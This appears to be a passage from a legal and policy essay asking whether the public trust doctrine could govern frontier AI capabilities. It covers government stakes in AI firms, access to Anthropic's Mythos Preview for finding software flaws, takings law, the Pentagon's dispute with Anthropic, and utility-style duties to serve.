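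If the aim is public safety, the golden share seems more useful for an AI company than the 5 percent. An owner of 5 percent can't stop the release of a dangerous model and has a financial reason not to try. The government was already making such decisions as a regulator. On July 1, 2026, the Commerce Department lifted export controls it had placed on Anthropic's newest models a few days earlier. Axios pointed out that a stake in OpenAI would give the government its own interest in whether to limit a release.

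If an AI company were worth $1 trillion and holding back a risky model lowered its value by a tenth, the public would lose $5 billion on a 5 percent stake and $50 billion on a half share. Officials who gave weight to that loss would not be disloyal as the sister would be if she sold the child's house cheaply to her husband, because the public would benefit from both the money and the safety. But the next budget would include the $50 billion and leave out the risk. Sanders's bill reduces this problem by listing public safety among the commissioners' goals and leaving out profit, though the promised payments would still give them a reason to seek profit.

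Foreign governments may also trust companies less if the state owns part of them. Quartz compared a partly state-owned OpenAI to the Chinese company Huawei. American officials have long doubted that Huawei is independent of its government.

### Whether a shareholder is a trustee

Sanders's bill calls the fund a "trust fund", but in the federal budget that is mostly an accounting term. The government owns the money in such funds, and Congress can usually change what it is for. The bill lets the president remove a commissioner for neglect or misconduct and requires the commission to publish its votes every quarter. It gives citizens no right to sue if the commissioners manage the shares badly.

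Alaska's experience shows that a claim on income may be worth little without such a right. The state has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and Sanders's bill cites it as a model. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend. A state senator and two former senators sued, and Alaska's supreme court ruled against them the next year because the dividend, like any other spending, depended on the legislature's annual budget. Alaska's constitution does protect the fund's principal, which the state may use only for investments that earn income.

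Voting rights don't make the government a trustee either. It can use its golden share to keep a steel mill open, whether to protect the country's steel supply or to help the president win Pennsylvania. A steelworker or taxpayer who objects has no obvious claim as a beneficiary.

Pennsylvania's gas royalties are closer to a trust, because a citizens' group could sue to make the state spend them as its constitution requires. Congress could make Sanders's fund more like a trust by forbidding the sale of the shares, fixing the purposes of the payments and letting citizens sue. A later Congress could still repeal all of this, as Congress did with public ownership of uranium in 1964.

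## Whether the doctrine can reach AI capabilities that companies built

A government could hold data, computers or shares without owning any AI model. A bolder use of the public trust doctrine would apply it to an AI capability itself, such as the ability to find flaws in software. The argument runs as follows:

1. The whole public has an interest in some AI capability much like its interest in a harbor.
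2. Private control of that capability substantially impairs the public's interest.
3. The state has control of the capability or may lawfully acquire it.
4. A state that has such control may not permanently give it up.

Even if all of this is true, the state doesn't have to acquire anything. Illinois already had the lakebed, and Field held only that it could not give it up permanently. Under this argument, a government could take control of an AI capability but could not then hand it back.

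The argument as a whole is a reconstruction, but writers have defended parts of it. The *Public AI White Paper* argues that some capabilities matter so much for taking part in public life that everyone should have access to them, which is close to the claim about the public's interest. Huq applies the doctrine itself to personal data held by private companies, but not to AI capabilities.

Blumm and Moses argue that private control of natural resources harms the public. Fried argues in *Who Governs the Machine?* that once governments depend on a company's AI models, the company gains leverage from its power to cut off access. This argument concerns the government's dependence more than the public's, so applying Field's test of substantial impairment to an AI capability is a new step.

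Some writers also want the state to take control, as Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). Field barred states from giving up control, at least of harbors. Blumm and Schaffer think the trust binds the federal government too, but the appeals court in *Alec L.* treated the doctrine as a matter of state law. Congress would therefore probably have to create a federal trust over AI by statute, which a later Congress could repeal.

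### Who got to use Claude Mythos Preview

Software flaws make a good test because almost everyone depends on the same few browsers and operating systems. In a typical flaw, a program copies text into a space too small for it, and the excess overwrites nearby memory. Exploiting the flaw takes a different skill from finding it, because the attacker has to choose excess text that makes the computer do what they want.

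On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to the model and up to $100 million in credits so that they could repair their software, but it did not put the model on general sale. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the program as limited to a few major technology companies.

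Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 well-known organizations was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. A private company was deciding whose software got this kind of inspection first. A firm that wrote software for hospital pumps could ask to join but had no right to be admitted. Its position was a little like that of a Chicago merchant who had to ask the railroad for a dock.

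But a harbor becomes more valuable as more ships use it, while a tool for breaking into computers becomes more dangerous as more people have it. The public wants hospitals, but not extortion gangs, to have the model. It needs a say in who gets access, as it did with plutonium, and open access would defeat that purpose.

A defender of the argument could reply that the shared software is what corresponds to the harbor, and that Mythos is a tool for repairing or damaging it. This version is more convincing, but it supports a milder remedy, in which the state limits how the tool is used without owning it. California did this when it stopped miners from dumping debris in the American River without taking ownership of their water cannon.

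### A lead of about seven months

The claim that private control impairs the public's interest is harder to defend, because other companies were close behind. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index. Leading models had improved on it at a roughly steady rate since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. At that rate, an ordinary leading model would have caught up around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

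Epoch AI could not tell how large an advance Mythos Preview was at finding software flaws, because Project Glasswing brought a surge of spending and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The startup AISLE claimed that some small models that anyone can download recognized several of the flaws Anthropic had publicized, though recognizing a known flaw is probably easier than finding a new one. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms.

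Chicago's harbor is a misleading analogy for what Anthropic had. Chicago had one lakefront, and the railroad's grant had no end date. AI companies each build their own capabilities, and Anthropic was a few months ahead of the others. Justice Field worried about a permanent loss of public control, and a lead that short is closer to a short lease.

Still, seven months is a long time in computer security. An attacker can use a working exploit within hours, while a hospital may take months to install a repair. Having several suppliers helps the hospital only if at least one will serve it. If every leading company reserved its strongest model for the same big customers, the hospital would be no better off than with a single supplier. A company might also use a strong model to build the next one faster, until nobody could catch up. That would be much more like the Chicago grant, but the Mythos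 figures don't show it happening.

Competition also makes public ownership less useful. Field could keep the lakebed public because nobody could make another one. If the government had taken over Mythos Preview in April and promised never to release it, other companies would probably have built something equivalent within about a year.

### Made by companies, never held by a state

Private companies made these models, and no government ever held them. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, compare AI with oil but note that AI companies bring the resource with them and offer it for sale. Foreign oil companies had to ask governments for access because the oil lay in particular countries. A state can't give away something it never had, so Field's rule doesn't apply until the state acquires the capability.

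That people made the capability is not a serious obstacle by itself. Factories made the plutonium that Congress brought into public ownership, and India's Supreme Court has applied the doctrine to Futala Lake, which a local ruler built. But the US government had paid for the plutonium plants, and the lake was a ruler's project from the start. In the cases where a court used the doctrine against a private owner, the public's claim to the resource was older than the owner's, and the public has no such claim to Mythos.

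Senator Sanders's point that AI draws on humanity's collective intelligence is a reasonable argument for sharing the profits. It is a weaker argument for control over AI capabilities such as hacking, because a novelist whose book helped train a model never had any say over who could break into a computer.

Many courts have been reluctant to follow Sax even on natural resources, so a judge would also have to be unusually bold to apply the doctrine to companies' AI capabilities. A government could avoid the problem by building its own models, and *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023) argues for this kind of public AI. The government would then hold the capability from the beginning and could put it in trust, though it would have to spend heavily to keep up with the companies.

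### What the state would have to pay

Illinois got the lakebed back without paying for it because, on Field's reasoning, the railroad's title had been subject to the trust from the start. Los Angeles lost water without compensation for much the same reason. An AI company's ownership of its models was never subject to such a trust, so if the government seized a model, the company could argue that this was a taking and demand compensation.

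An AI company's takings claim would probably rest on trade secrets. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that AI companies often have no other legal protection. A model's weights come from a mathematical process and have no human author, so copyright doesn't cover them, and patents fit only some inventions. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets count as private property under the Takings Clause. Pesticide makers had given test data to a federal agency while the law guaranteed its secrecy, and the Court held that the agency could not use that data to approve competing products without paying.

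A judge would first ask whether the government had wiped out all of the property's economic value. If it hadn't, the judge would weigh the size of the loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and whether the government's act resembled an ordinary seizure. Publishing a model's weights would end their secrecy, so it might count as a total loss. Musser knows of only one case in which a court struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets. In that case, Massachusetts had tried to make tobacco companies disclose their formulas, and the two judges in the majority disagreed about why that was unconstitutional. Copying the weights for a public agency would be a closer question, because the company could still sell access to its own copy.

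Elon Musk's company xAI has already used the Takings Clause to challenge a much smaller demand. In December 2025 it sued over a California law that requires AI developers to publish general information about their training data. In March 2026 a federal court declined to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that such general information would reveal secrets. The company appealed.

The Takings Clause requires payment but doesn't forbid the purchase. If the government had bought Mythos Preview in April 2026, it would have paid a high price for an ability that rivals might soon have offered too. Schneier and Sanders's plan would cost less because it depends on investors turning against the companies first.

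The government could also set its terms in advance. Musser suggests that lawmakers avoid promising secrecy for information that companies must submit to get a license, and that they let an arbitrator decide what compensation a company deserves. Congress could attach conditions to the use of federal supercomputers or land. A company that trained its next model under those terms would find it harder to object to them later.

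### Control without ownership

Justice Shiras thought Illinois could protect the harbor by regulating the railroad. The US government's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026 supports him, because regulation stopped two AI models about as fast as an owner could have. On June 9 Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a public version with tighter limits on hacking. Three days later the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals worldwide, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fried writes that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions within weeks, reportedly after the company agreed to strengthen safeguards and give the government access to future models before their release.

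OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) also favors regulation. It proposes a national framework that builds on state safety laws and a stronger federal institution for AI safety. OpenAI has an obvious reason to prefer rules to a government takeover, but the rules could still be adequate.

Field's answer to Shiras applies here too. Safety rules work better for stopping a release than for making a company serve someone it has turned away. Although the June order could shut down Mythos 5, it could not get the maker of hospital pumps into Project Glasswing.

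### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Public ownership would protect the public only if the government used the model well. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what each fears from the other.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military work had always barred two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a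 supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

The government's best argument is that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military decisions. Fried points out that people disagree about what counts as a weapon, or as a human "in the loop", and thinks legislatures, courts and military authorities should settle such questions. If every supplier wrote its own rules, an operation might satisfy one company's policy and break another's. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) adds that the military can't plan reliably around a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system.

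Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. The restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or directly see how the military used the model.

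Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, and the courts ruled differently on each designation. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set one aside. She held that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing the government. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that its good intentions didn't matter under the broader law. He found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

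Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a supplier's open enforcement of its own terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

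On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary almost unchecked power over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on November 20, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because the court has reversed several rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

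The dispute is some evidence that private control can matter to the public, because an unelected company was setting limits on the armed forces. But it also shows a danger in public ownership. If the government had owned Claude, no supplier's contract would have barred the Pentagon from using it for mass surveillance. Field's rule would not have helped, because it mainly limits how a state disposes of a resource, not how the state uses it.

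A trust that limited use might help if citizens could enforce it, but their prospects are poor. The appeals court held that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A citizen who suspected that a military model was being secretly misused would also have less evidence than Anthropic did. Congress could do more by passing a law on both disputed uses. The law would bind the Pentagon no matter who owned the model and would answer Fried's complaint that companies are making political decisions.

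Governments have also been careless with hacking tools. In 2017 somebody published an exploit called EternalBlue, which most researchers believe the US National Security Agency had built and lost. Within weeks, criminals or spies used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The agency already had strong reasons to keep its tool secret, and a legal ban on giving it away would not have stopped the theft.

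### Beneficiaries in other countries

A harbor mostly serves the region around it, but people everywhere use the same browsers. If the US government held Mythos in trust for Americans, a hospital in Lyon would have no claim on it. The June order, whose whole purpose was to cut off foreigners, shows how this could go wrong. Fried recounts that France's official advisory council on AI described the suspension as the long-feared "kill switch" in action.

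International law has a wider idea, the common heritage of humankind. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea applies it to the minerals of the deep seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, and the International Seabed Authority regulates mining there. The Moon Agreement of 1979 applies it to the moon, but no spacefaring country has joined. Countries have argued for decades about whether mining must benefit poorer countries in particular. In *Common Heritage as Public Trust*, Mirasola hopes to get past that argument by borrowing from the public trust doctrine. For each resource, he would have countries settle what the trust covers, who benefits, who protects the resource and how, and what the beneficiaries can do if the trustee fails.

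For Mythos, all of these are hard to settle except who benefits, which would be everyone who uses software. The thing held in trust would be an ability that several companies have to different degrees. No international body has a copy of the model or the staff to run it, and a hospital in Lyon would have no court to go to. The seabed was also easier because it lay outside every country. The leading models belong to companies in a few countries whose governments regard them as strategic assets and are unlikely to share control.

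A national trustee could still help foreigners without owing them a duty. When a company repairs a flaw in its browser, the repair protects users in France as well as in the United States. But intelligence agencies sometimes keep a flaw secret so that they can use it against other countries. A government that owed duties only to its own citizens would have to weigh their safety against what its spies could learn, but it could ignore the safety of foreigners.

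### The only wharf in the port

An older rule could protect the public from excessive fees without the state owning any model. Matthew Hale, who separated the public's right to sail from private title to the soil, wrote that the owner of an ordinary private wharf could charge whatever customers would pay. But if everyone who came to the port had to use one wharf, its owner could charge only reasonable and moderate fees. The rule applied even when the monopoly might be temporary, as in Hale's example of a new port where nobody had yet built a second wharf.

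The US Supreme Court adopted Hale's rule in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Much of the Midwest's grain passed through 14 large storage buildings in Chicago, called elevators. Nine firms controlled them and agreed on prices every year. Illinois set a maximum price and required the elevators to accept grain from anyone. The firm of Munn and Scott charged more than the maximum. Chief Justice Waite upheld the law, reasoning that people who devote their property to a use in which the public has an interest must let the public control that use. The owners kept their elevators but received no compensation from the state.

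Justice Field dissented in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) because he thought the decision put every business in the state at the mercy of the legislature. Fifteen years later, he wrote the Court's opinion in *Illinois Central*, which held that Illinois could not give away control of Chicago's harbor.

*Munn* fits AI companies better than the harbor case does. Private firms had built the elevators, the state had never owned them, and the Court found a virtual monopoly even though nine firms controlled them. The comparison is imperfect because the nine firms had agreed on their prices, while AI companies compete hard on theirs.

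Railroads and shipping companies could always refuse dangerous cargo, and a duty to serve AI customers could have similar exceptions. Without them, a company would have to give everyone access to a model that can break into computers, which would be disastrous. Congress could require Anthropic to publish its conditions for access to a model like Mythos, apply them equally to every applicant, charge a reasonable price and explain each refusal. A small company that makes the control software for 300 water utilities, for example, could show that it met the security conditions, and could appeal if Anthropic turned it down but admitted a competitor.

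Congress would have to pass a law for this, because *Munn* permits such rules but does not create them. In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), a case about milk prices, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that states may control prices only in a special class of businesses, so Congress would not have to prove that an AI company resembles a wharf. The law would still have to leave the company a fair return, or the takings objection would apply again. The regulator would also need to act quickly. California took eleven years to turn the Mono Lake ruling into a required lake level, and an AI company's lead of a few months would disappear well before then.

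### Promises not to regulate

Governments could also be barred from contracting away their power to regulate AI. *Stone v. Mississippi* already largely bars states from doing so. Suppose a state, to attract a large data center, promises the developer that it will pass no new AI safety laws for 25 years. Under Waite's reasoning, the next legislature could pass one anyway. But it might not be able to cancel a tax exemption from the same deal, because courts have often enforced those as contracts.

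The same bar would be useful in deals between AI companies and the federal government. Prospect suggests that Altman might consider giving the government a 5 percent stake in OpenAI a bargain if it protected the company from regulation. Under the bar, the government could accept the shares, but a promise not to regulate the company in return would not bind a later Congress.

Most of the objections to public ownership of a model don't apply to this claim. The government already has the power to regulate, so it doesn't have to take that power from a company or pay for it, and officials don't need to possess the model. The claim rests on Field's argument about the discretion of later legislatures, and that argument doesn't depend on a trust.

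But the bar would still let a government choose not to regulate. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. If the moratorium had passed, it would have been an ordinary statute, and the states would have had to wait for it to expire or for Congress to repeal it. A government may also have to pay damages when it changes the law after promising not to, as the savings bank case showed.

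The power to regulate is also less useful to a government that can't do without the company. In March 2026 the Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. By August, according to Judge Lin, the government was discussing working with Anthropic on Mythos.
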